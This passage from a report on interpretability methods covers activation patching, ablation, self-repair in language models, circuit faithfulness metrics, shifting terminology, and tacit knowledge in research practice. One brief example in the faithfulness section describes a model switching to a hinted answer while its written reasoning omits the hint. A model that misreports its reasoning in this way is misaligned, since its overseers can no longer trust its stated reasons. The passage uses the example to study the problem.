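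Vig's results for neurons look very different from those for attention. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of all neurons sum to 4.0, while patching all of them together gives 112.3. Vig and colleagues infer that neurons "combine synergistically". Part of this gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio, because changes that add in the logits multiply in a ratio. If two neurons each double the ratio, their separate effects are 1 and 1, but their joint effect is 3. A total effect of 112.3 means that the ratio grew about 113-fold, and the natural logarithm of 113 is 4.7. Thousands of neurons with tiny effects that add in the logits would therefore have separate effects summing to about 4.7, not far from 4.0. The match is worse for GPT-2 large, where the logarithm is 4.6 and the sum only 2.1, so the metric is unlikely to explain the whole gap. "Synergistic" is correct for the ratio but ambiguous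 as a description of the network. The attention result is less affected, because its total effect was only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and adding and multiplying small changes give nearly the same result.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues came across self-repair while trying to automate ablation experiments. On each of 1,209 factual prompts, they gave every layer of their 7-billion-parameter model an unembedding score, which measures the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, and an ablation score, which measures its total effect. They expected the ablation score to be at least as large as the unembedding score, because ablation removes the layer's direct effect and may also break later layers that rely on it. In most layers the two scores were barely correlated, and on most prompts the ablation score was smaller.

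To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 raised the same answer's logit much more than before, while the effects of the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs in the intact model often lower the top answer's logit, which they call erasure, and these MLPs lowered it less after the ablation of an attention layer that had raised it. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

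The paper uses "Hydra effect" in two senses. It introduces the name for an attention layer that takes over from another, but later says the Hydra effect explains 92% of the variance in downstream changes when layer 23 is ablated. It also reports that almost all of the response to this ablation comes from MLPs that erase less. The ambiguity matters because the two mechanisms have different implications for the ablated layer.

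A small model in the paper helps to show the difference. The output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is a component that equals the input $u$, and $f$ is a later component that responds to it. There are two ways to make the output stay the same when we set $x$ to 0:

| | $f$ in the intact model | $f$ after we set $x$ to 0 | Output in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $-u$ | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | $u$ | $u$ |

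With erasure, $x$ makes no net difference to the intact model's output, whereas with self-repair, $x$ supplies the whole output and $f$ compensates only after the ablation. The total effect of $x$ is zero in both cases and its direct effect is the same, so we can distinguish them only by looking at what $f$ does in the intact model.

A small ablation effect therefore shows that the model can do without the component while everything else is available. It does not show that the component was unused before the ablation, or that the model could do without it if other components were missing too. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), removing the three name-writing heads in GPT-2 small changes the logit difference by only 0.28 out of 2.57, but removing them along with the eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

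Wang's team suggested that backup heads arise from dropout. McGrath and colleagues say they disprove this, because their model was trained without dropout. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

### What counts as repair

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extends the work from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. This is a legitimate local definition, but it is broader than the everyday sense of "repair" because it covers anything that makes the logit fall by less than the lost direct effect, whether or not another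 component takes over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. Some of the self-repair came from the normalisation step before the unembedding. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the network divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains, without any other component changing its behaviour. They write that they had at first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally, and that this finding made them more cautious.

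Rushing and Nanda's estimate of the size of this effect changes meaning within the paper. They measure the effect of normalisation as about 30% of the head's direct effect, but their summary describes the figure as possibly 30% of *self-repair*. If self-repair restores half of a direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the self-repair. The summary therefore misreports the measurement, although they warn that the number is only a rough indication.

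They are not very worried about the consequences for circuit research. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head will normally still stand out when self-repair hides part of its effect. Researchers are more likely to miss borderline heads, and heads on narrow tasks where the repair is almost complete.

### Backups and counterweights

Researchers still disagree about whether other components actually take over the work of a removed one. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict. When the name-writing heads are removed, these two have less to suppress, and the reduced suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair. The paper found that other backup heads work differently.

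Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair is of the first kind. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons step by step from their normal activation, which they call a dose of $\lambda = 1$, to the activation for the opposite statement, at $\lambda = -1$. At each step they measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should show a bend. Instead, 68 of 81 units roughly followed a straight line,

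$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ are constants for the unit. In 52 of them the slope was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights, because they respond against the signal at all times and an ablation only reveals it. In their view, zero, mean and resample ablation each apply a dose that nobody chose, which differs from prompt to prompt.

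Gong and colleagues, by contrast, describe backups as "dormant" until the main heads fail. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because a unit can look dormant even though its response is linear. A unit that follows $E = 0.3 - 0.3\lambda$ contributes nothing in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$) and 0.3 at $\lambda = 0$. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one task and only units whose output vectors relate to words for truth or falsehood, so switch-like backups may well exist in other tasks or units.

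On either account, scores from the intact model can miss backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. Their method, which requires knowing the main heads in advance, ranks each other head by how much its ablation effect grows once the main heads are removed. It ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly reports that compensation in an image model depended on what the ablated block computed, not on the size of the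 disturbance.

Self-repair also complicates comparisons between models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated heads that retrieve names in six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, and compared the models at the point where ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct effect. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network more than made up the loss, and the logit difference rose by about 0.05. In the largest, with 12 billion, it fell by about 0.38. Much of this gap came from heads that suppress the predicted name. These heads reduce the intact logit difference by about 25% in the small model but only 5% in the large one, so the large model has much less suppression to release. Someone who compared only the ablation scores would conclude that the retrieval heads matter in the large model and not in the small one, although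 the direct effect removed was the same.

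## Mechanism, circuit and faithfulness

Patching and ablation give researchers a score for each component. Researchers then use these scores to explain the model, saying that certain components form a "circuit", that the circuit is the model's "mechanism" for a task, and that it is "faithful" to the model. Each of these three words has several meanings, some of which imply much more than the scores can support.

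### Causal mechanisms and reverse engineering

In the literature on causality, a mechanism connects causes to effects. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, define it as a function that computes some variables of a causal model from others, such as the rule $B = A$ in the toy model. Mueller and colleagues define it as the whole chain from cause to effect, which in the toy model could be $x \to A \to B \to Y$. Under either definition, someone who claims to have found a mechanism has to show what would happen if the cause were different.

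The best-known definition of mechanistic interpretability has no such requirement. In 2021, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described it as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. This definition states a goal but doesn't specify what evidence would show that it had been reached. Mueller and colleagues point out that the field therefore includes sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into features. These are correlational because they describe what activations contain without changing anything. Conversely, the method LIME intervenes, but only on a model's inputs, so it is causal without being mechanistic.

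Saphra and Wiegreffe find four senses of "mechanistic interpretability" in use, two technical and two cultural. The last two columns show how each sense applies to a study that only trains a sparse autoencoder and to one that only uses LIME.

| Sense | What counts | Autoencoder study | LIME study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | finding causal mechanisms inside the network | no | no |
| Broad technical | any description of a model's internals | yes | no |
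| Narrow cultural | work from the mechanistic interpretability community | depends on who did it | depends on who did it |
| Broad cultural | any interpretability research in AI | yes | yes |

Some researchers, including Mueller and colleagues, prefer a stricter version of the narrow technical sense, in which an explanation must cover the whole path from input to output. Induction heads would then be only part of a mechanism. These heads help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by attending to the token after an earlier "A". A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the heads' output into a prediction.

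### How a method's name came to mark a community

The cultural senses come from what Saphra and Wiegreffe call a historical accident. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of posts that began at OpenAI in 2020. Most interpretability research at the time dealt with image classifiers and used saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. Olah wanted a name that set the study of circuits apart from this work.

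In 2021, Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of their models since at least 2016, and their workshop, BlackboxNLP, had been popular since 2018. They already analysed single neurons and attention heads, sometimes with causal interventions, so the term "mechanistic interpretability" now distinguished two groups of people rather than a new method from an old one. Many of the newcomers had entered the field because they worried about existential risk, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums and chat servers that the earlier group rarely read.

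In a 2022 guide, Nanda writes that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and points to its culture and "research taste". Nanda credits activation patching to a paper by Meng and colleagues, but counts only the technique as mechanistic, not the paper. As the newer community attracted students and grants, members of the older community also began to use its name, which gave the term its broad cultural sense.

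Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older field, and part of their evidence for the rift is a collection of social media posts, so they describe it from one side. But their main point does not depend on the history. The word "mechanistic" in a title is ambiguous, and a reader cannot infer from it that the study involved any interventions.

Mueller and colleagues changed the label in their survey from "causal" to "mechanistic" interpretability. The 2024 version had the subtitle "A History, Survey, and Theoretical Grounding of Causal Interpretability", which they replaced in the journal version of March 2026 with "Surveying Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP Through the Lens of Causal Mediation Analysis". In the 2024 introduction, they wrote that *causal* interpretability aims to extract causal graphs of how a network's intermediate computations mediate its outputs, and in 2026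 they wrote almost the same sentence about *mechanistic* interpretability. However, a footnote in the new version defines the field as any study of internal components that aims to understand, explain or modify a model's behaviour. Both are legitimate local definitions, but they differ on whether work on sparse autoencoders counts, so "mechanistic" is ambiguous even within the survey.

### Three tests for a circuit

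"Circuit" had already changed meaning once by the time it became common in language model research. The nodes of Olah's circuits were features, meaning interpretable directions in a network's activations. Wang and colleagues used attention heads as nodes instead and acknowledged that their definition was coarser.

They also needed a way to run a circuit by itself. For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation on prompts with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is right but keeps whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when only the circuit $C$ runs normally, and $F(M)$ the same quantity for the full model. Wang and colleagues then proposed three criteria:

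- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every node $v$ in the circuit there is a subset $K$, not containing $v$, for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

The completeness criterion is meant to detect backup circuits. Suppose a model has two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gets the answer right if either one works. A proposed circuit containing only $C_1$ is faithful but incomplete, because if we knock out all of $C_1$, the model still succeeds through $C_2$, while the proposed circuit has nothing left. The two together are complete, and they also pass the minimality test, since each node of $C_1$ matters once $C_2$ is removed.

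The full model's logit difference was 3.56, and the 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of it, hence the often-quoted figure that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. Every node passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the model's score. Completeness was harder to establish, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst cases found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full logit difference. Wang and colleagues say that their circuit fails the most challenging tests.

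They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that make the correct name less likely. Its gap was only 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness than the fuller circuit. But random knockouts easily showed it was incomplete.

The formulas do not always match the ordinary meaning of the terms. In *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, Niels and Iván describe a model in which node $A$ does the whole task and two other nodes always output −1 and +1, which cancel. Removing either of these two alone ruins the answer, so all three nodes pass the minimality test, even though $A$ by itself is also faithful, complete and minimal. Wang's criteria therefore do not identify a single circuit, even in theory.

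### From "a circuit" to "the circuit"

Wang's team claims only that a set of heads in GPT-2 small does most of one task, on sentences built from 15 templates, when the other heads are set to average values. Later papers usually shorten this claim to "the IOI circuit", after the task, indirect object identification. The phrase is harmless if it means the circuit that Wang's team found, but it can also mean the only part of the model that does the task, which nobody had shown.

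Common methods encourage the stronger reading. A summary of Heimersheim and Nanda's advice on patching says that a successful noising experiment implies that the components "are part of the circuit", which presupposes that a circuit exists. Automated methods take a set of prompts and return one subgraph. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes this as an unstated hypothesis that a single mechanism implements the task. The usual procedure never checks whether the model handles all the prompts in the same way, and it returns only one circuit even if the model handles them differently.

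### Faithful to what?

"Faithfulness" has at least four meanings in the research that interpretability draws on. Statisticians who infer causal graphs from data call the data faithful to a graph if the only independences in the data are those the graph implies. An explanation of a model's decision is faithful if it reflects how the model reached that decision. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's score. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

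The erasure example from McGrath and colleagues shows that the first three differ. In it, a later component exactly cancels an earlier one, so the output is 0 for every input.

- In the causal-discovery sense, faithfulness fails. The input and output are independent in the data, although arrows lead from one to the other, and an algorithm that assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude that there was no connection.
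- In the circuit sense, an empty circuit is perfectly faithful. If we set both components to 0, the output is still 0.
- In the explanation sense, the empty circuit is unfaithful, because it leaves out the cancellation, which is all that this network does.

The chain-of-thought sense of faithfulness applies the explanation sense to the model's own account of its reasoning. Suppose a prompt hints that the answer is C, and the model switches to C without mentioning the hint in its written reasoning. That reasoning is unfaithful, and no circuit faithfulness score could have revealed this.

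The causal-discovery sense of "faithfulness" is almost unrelated in meaning to the others, but the circuit sense seems to have drifted from the explanation sense. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, move from one to the other within a paragraph. They say that a faithful explanation reflects a model's underlying reasoning, then say they will measure this by how similar the ablated model's outputs are to the full model's. That definition is legitimate within the paper, but it is weaker than the name suggests. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that earlier papers had used the word in different ways, so it gives its own definition. Mueller and colleagues add "counterfactual faithfulness", meaning that behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts when someone intervenes on a specific part of the proposed mechanism.

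Wang and colleagues had some evidence of the stronger kind. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence that repeated it, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

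### How much the score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into a circuit's faithfulness score: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or the connections between them, what value to insert, which token positions to include, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven well-known papers and found that no two used the same combination.

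The 87% for Wang's circuit is sensitive to several of them. Wang's team described the circuit as heads joined by particular connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves every connection among the remaining heads intact. When Miller and colleagues cut the connections outside the circuit instead, the average score rose to nearly 150%, as they report in a forum post of the same title. At that score, the isolated circuit prefers the right name much more strongly than the model does, so it matches the model less closely, and the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is about 1.8 instead of 0.46. Replacing averages with activations from individual prompts lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Alexandre Variengien, one of Wang's co-authors, also got a lower figure from causal scrubbing, which resamples activations and selects paths instead of heads.

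A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on when the averaging is done. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model's differences on two prompts are 1 and 4, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the score is 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 75%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that this second method gave substantially higher scores on the real data, where some individual prompts exceeded 10,000%. A circuit can therefore have an average score near 100% but match the model on few individual prompts.

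Another case is a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Miller and colleagues replaced mean ablation with resampling. Mean ablation of the whole model leaves it guessing, with 33% accuracy, but each resampled prompt is about an athlete in a different sport, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The researchers note that this result does not refute the original study, which aimed to find where recall happens rather than to isolate a full circuit.

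A compiled Tracr model suggests that the correct circuit itself can depend on the kind of ablation, so these results may not just mean that some tests are better than others. The model computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. An earlier study used zero ablation to define the correct circuit, then marked down three algorithms that searched by resampling. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, and made every algorithm test connections.

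Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit can be optimal for a set of prompts only relative to a specified ablation, because the ablation partly determines the task. In Wang's case, they suggest zero ablation for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that only chooses which name. A reader of the forum post objected that "mean ablation" is ambiguous, because averages over general web text would also remove the decision to output a name. The reader was told that the wording had been imprecise.

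The same thing can happen with ordinary trained models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations hardly vary between questions. The neurons matter to the answer, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital.

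### Many circuits for one task

Even when the ablation is fixed, different circuits can perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for subgraphs that could do Wang's task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised each new subgraph for overlapping with earlier ones. They found two, each with about 1,200 connections, that chose the right name every time. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the combined total, which is close to the overlap expected by chance. Over 20 such searches, average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 of the 7,382 connections used were common to all. Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid realisation among many and should no longer be described as *the* mechanism.

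The evidence that the task has no single circuit is strong, but the evidence that its circuits have no common core is weaker. The few connections the circuits shared still produced the right name more than 90% of the time when run alone, and three connections alone did so 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model changed almost nothing, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. Chen and colleagues could find good circuits without the three only after splitting the task by which name comes first in the sentence.

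Their test is also easier to pass than Wang's, because a circuit only has to give the right name the higher probability, by any margin. The three-connection circuit runs through head 7 in layer 10, one of the two heads that Wang's team had found working against the right name. With its other inputs set to zero, this head has no information about where to attend, so it probably attends evenly and suppresses the repeated name twice and the right name once. The right name then gets the higher probability, though hardly by the method that the intact model uses. When Chen and colleagues ran another search method and required circuits to match the model's full range of predictions, the least similar pair shared 34% of their connections, compared with 6.4% when the circuits only had to get the task right. Some of the variety among circuits therefore comes from a weak definition of faithfulness.

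Smaller groups of components vary too. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons on two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King*. Inserting activations from a simpler question changed the model's preferred answer to the riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Across three models, inserting activations into the full group changed the preferred answer in this way on 28 questions. On 17 of them, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it. Such pairs were less common when the model was confident of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the data.

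A circuit can also fail to be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components consist largely of the same MLPs whatever the task. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026) traces part of the instability to the effects themselves, which vary widely between inputs, and reports that circuit discovery amplifies this variation.

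Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Chen's. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one task, copying a token from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each worked on the other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences between circuits were visible only when they kept exactly the connections in each circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, as many studies do, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid them.

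Chen and colleagues report many mechanisms for a task, while Makou and colleagues report one, and Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers. The experiments differ, but much of the conflict comes from how the papers define "mechanism". Chen and colleagues call each working subgraph a mechanism, so two subgraphs with little overlap are two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues use the word for the computation that a subgraph carries out, so 75 different subgraphs can share one mechanism. Both definitions are legitimate within their own papers, but each paper's headline claim would be wrong under the other's definition.

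## Tacit knowledge in code, tutorials and forums

Most of the papers discussed so far include their formulas, but two people who follow the same formula can still get different results. A formula for patching doesn't specify which prompts to compare, which run to alter or how to score the output. Researchers learn to make these choices from library code, courses, forum posts and one another.

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi used "tacit knowledge" to mean know-how that people have but do not put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) adapted the idea to laboratories. He means knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact, but that nobody has set out, or can set out, in formulas, diagrams or written instructions. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says he is interested in how knowledge spreads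 through groups, while Polanyi was interested in what an individual knows. Collins had already submitted his first paper on the subject when a referee told him he was writing about "tacit knowledge".

### What the laser builders could not get from print

In that paper, *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins studied physicists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He interviewed members of seven British laboratories and later of the North American laboratories that had helped them. Much had been written about the laser by then, but nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The physicists succeeded after visits, phone calls or the arrival of someone from a laboratory that already had one. Four of the twelve transfers of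 skill that Collins mapped involved a person moving for a long period.

The circuit diagram for one laser correctly showed what to connect, but not how long one of the wires could be. *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, in Physics Today, explains that people who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold a large capacitor close to the top electrode. People who had only the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the electrode was then too long, and its inductance stopped the laser from working.

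Instructions could also suggest a requirement that did not exist. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. A third built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

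The British universities were competing, and some physicists deliberately withheld information. They answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, knowing that visitors would not think to ask about many of the important details.

### Unsaid or unsayable

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* knowledge is tacit only because of circumstances, such as an expert keeping a secret or not realising what the learner needs to hear. *Somatic* knowledge is a skill of the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* knowledge belongs to a social group, such as the sense of which moves are acceptable in a martial art. Collins thinks people could in principle explain the first two kinds but, as far as we can foresee, not the third. A learner cannot easily tell the three apart, because they all seem to require contact with someone who already knows.

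Collins says that, by this classification, much of what the laser builders knew was relational. A note on the diagram saying "keep this wire short" would have solved the capacitor problem. But Taber (2013), reviewing the book in which Collins set out the three kinds, uses craft knowledge that moves between laboratories only with people as an example of the *collective* kind. Someone who read only the review might conclude that no manual could have helped. The kinds usually occur together, so both accounts may be partly right, but "tacit" alone could mean either that nobody has written the knowledge down or that nobody can.

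In Collins's sapphire study, physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire crystal goes on vibrating, and for about 20 years no Western laboratory could match their results. A Glasgow group succeeded in 1999, after a Moscow physicist had twice worked in their laboratory. Some of what they learned was easy to state, such as hanging the crystal from a very short thread and saving the best vacuum for the final run. The right amount of grease on the thread was harder to describe. One experimenter could see from the band of grease on the crystal that there was slightly too little, but couldn't say how much was right. Collins suggests that papers should at least report how difficult an experiment was, including how many runs it took to succeed the first time and how many it takes now.

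### How Feynman diagrams changed in use

Even good written rules do not necessarily keep people using a method in the same way. The historian David Kaiser, in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, traces what happened to the line drawings that Richard Feynman introduced in 1948 to keep track of long calculations about electrons and light. Each line and junction represented part of an equation. Feynman's younger colleague Freeman Dyson soon published step-by-step instructions for drawing the diagrams and translating them into mathematics.

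Few physicists learned the method from those instructions alone. Dyson taught it in person to young researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who then took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students. Between 1949 and 1954, members of this network wrote more than four-fifths of the papers in the *Physical Review* that used the diagrams. Departments without such contacts didn't use the diagrams, even years after the instructions were in print. A few Soviet physicists learned from publications alone, but they picked up only one way of calculating, not the more improvised uses that spread in person.

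Those uses soon diverged from Feynman's. He had relied on the fact that each extra photon exchanged between two electrons multiplies a term by about 1/137, so a physicist can ignore all but the first few terms. For the forces between nuclear particles, the corresponding factor is between 7 and 57, so the terms grow. In 1951, Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any calculation of these forces that used his diagrams. Yet more than half of the diagram papers in the *Physical Review* were about nuclear topics, and fewer than a fifth used the diagrams for the detailed calculations Feynman intended.

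Some of these physicists used the diagrams as pictures of collisions, and others used them to judge which of two processes would be stronger without calculating either. Students at Columbia followed Dyson's rules, while a group at Berkeley almost entirely dismissed those rules. Kaiser attributes the differences to teachers, who chose what their students should work on. In this report's terms, most of these were legitimate local uses rather than mistakes, but a reader could not tell from the drawing alone which use a physicist had in mind.

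Interpretability has similar channels. In July 2023, Heimersheim and Nanda shared an early version of their guide to patching with scholars in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. They published the guide the following year. The advice therefore passed from teachers to students before publication, but this isn't evidence that the published version left anything out.

### Six choices in a patching experiment

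A newcomer who wants to patch a model has to make at least six choices. Many newcomers start with TransformerLens, a code library that Nanda created. The table below shows which of these choices are already fixed in the library's ready-made patching functions, alongside the available written advice.

| Choice | What the functions settle | Written advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | nothing | Nanda's 2023 post; Heimersheim and Nanda |
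| Direction | clean into corrupted | Nanda's 2023 post; Heimersheim and Nanda |
| Metric | nothing | Zhang and Nanda; Heimersheim and Nanda |
| Normalisation | nothing | Nanda's 2023 post, as a warning about scores of 50% |
| Replacement value | the activation from the clean run | *Causal scrubbing*; Heimersheim and Nanda |
| Token position | one position or all, depending on the function | the names of the functions |

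None of the six is a secret, but the library's documentation gives clear instructions on only about half of them. For the metric, it just suggests "loss, logit diff, etc". Nanda's post explains why the choice needs care. Suppose a model gives "Rome" a logit of 100 and every other token a logit of 0. If a patch lowers "Rome" to 0 and changes nothing else, the log-probability of "Paris" rises from −100 to about −11 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The patch seems to have added information about Paris, although the logit for "Paris" has not changed. The difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Berlin" would correctly stay at 0.

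### What the library's function returns

*Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025), a report from TransformerLens' automated tests, reproduces the source code for patching. The main function takes the corrupted prompt as `corrupted_tokens` and the saved clean activations as `clean_cache`. It runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts the clean activations one at a time.

The argument names therefore imply the direction. A user who wants to do noising can pass in the clean prompt as `corrupted_tokens` and the corrupted activations as `clean_cache`. The code will run because it cannot distinguish the two prompts, but both names will be wrong. Anyone who reads the script later will have to notice the swap to know which effect it measured.

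The function also returns the metric's value in the patched run without subtracting a baseline. The user has to make that comparison, either afterwards or inside the metric. If the logit difference is −3 in the corrupted run and −1 after a patch, the function returns −1, which looks as if the patch did harm, although it raised the logit difference by 2.

In the toy model from earlier sections, the choice of baseline determines which causal quantity we get. Suppose we swap the arguments, so that the input stays at $x = 1$ and $A$ takes the value 0 from the other run. With $Y$ as the metric, the function returns 1. Subtracting this from the clean output gives $10 - 1 = 9$, the total indirect effect. Subtracting the corrupted output from the patched output instead gives $1 - 0 = 1$, the natural direct effect (NDE) of the input. The documentation describes the module as "measuring the effect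 of the patch on the output", which is a fair summary of its purpose but is ambiguous about what the returned number represents.

The public documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.patching* says it "helps a lot" if the two prompts have the same number of tokens, but it doesn't explain what happens when they don't. When the function patches by position, it copies position 5 of the clean run into position 5 of the corrupted run, even if the words there don't correspond. If the clean prompt has one extra token near the start, every later position receives the activation of the preceding word. The code raises no error, and the results look normal. One more sentence in the documentation would prevent the mistake, just as a note about the wire would have helped the laser builders.

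### Definitions in other libraries and tutorials

The TransformerLens documentation wrongly credits activation patching to Meng's 2022 paper, as Nanda's glossary does. It cites no source from causal inference, though readers can reach that literature through Meng's paper, which cites Pearl. The library tdhook makes the connection more directly, describing its patching class as "causal mediation analysis" and citing Vig and colleagues. None of the class's arguments labels a run as clean or corrupted. Users of the two libraries can therefore run the same experiment and learn different names, origins and default directions for it.

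The documentation for graphpatch contains an example that patches clean activations into a corrupted run. It describes the idea as making a local change "and keeping everything else constant". Like Tan and colleagues' description of patching, this could mean that the rest of the network is free to respond or that it is frozen. The first reading is correct here, because the example patches a single part of the network and later parts respond.

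An online tutorial, *Activation Patching*, patches in the same direction but wrongly infers that if patching a component restores the clean output, the component carries information "necessary for the behavior". Heimersheim and Nanda would say "sufficient". Their OR circuit is a counterexample, because restoring $A$ brings back the output even though the model can produce it without $A$. A more charitable reading is that the *information* could be necessary even if this component's copy of it is not, but the experiment doesn't show that either.

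*Causal Interventions*, a set of online study notes, is more careful. It describes restoring a clean activation as "sufficiency-style evidence" and treats the corruption and the metric as part of any claim. Its reading list has six machine learning papers and nothing from causal inference. *Causal Interventions* does go too far in claiming that self-repair makes ablating a single component a "lower bound" on one kind of causal role, because ablation can also exaggerate a component's effect, as in the earlier zero-ablation example.

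Nanda tried to bring such definitions together in his glossary. In its introduction, he complains that the field's terms are scattered across papers not written as introductions, and he aims to make the glossary a "canonical source". Heimersheim and Nanda send beginners both to the glossary and to ARENA, a course with exercises in activation and path patching. Beginners who follow this advice will find several of Nanda's definitions in different places, and not all of them agree.

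### Two lectures with the same slides

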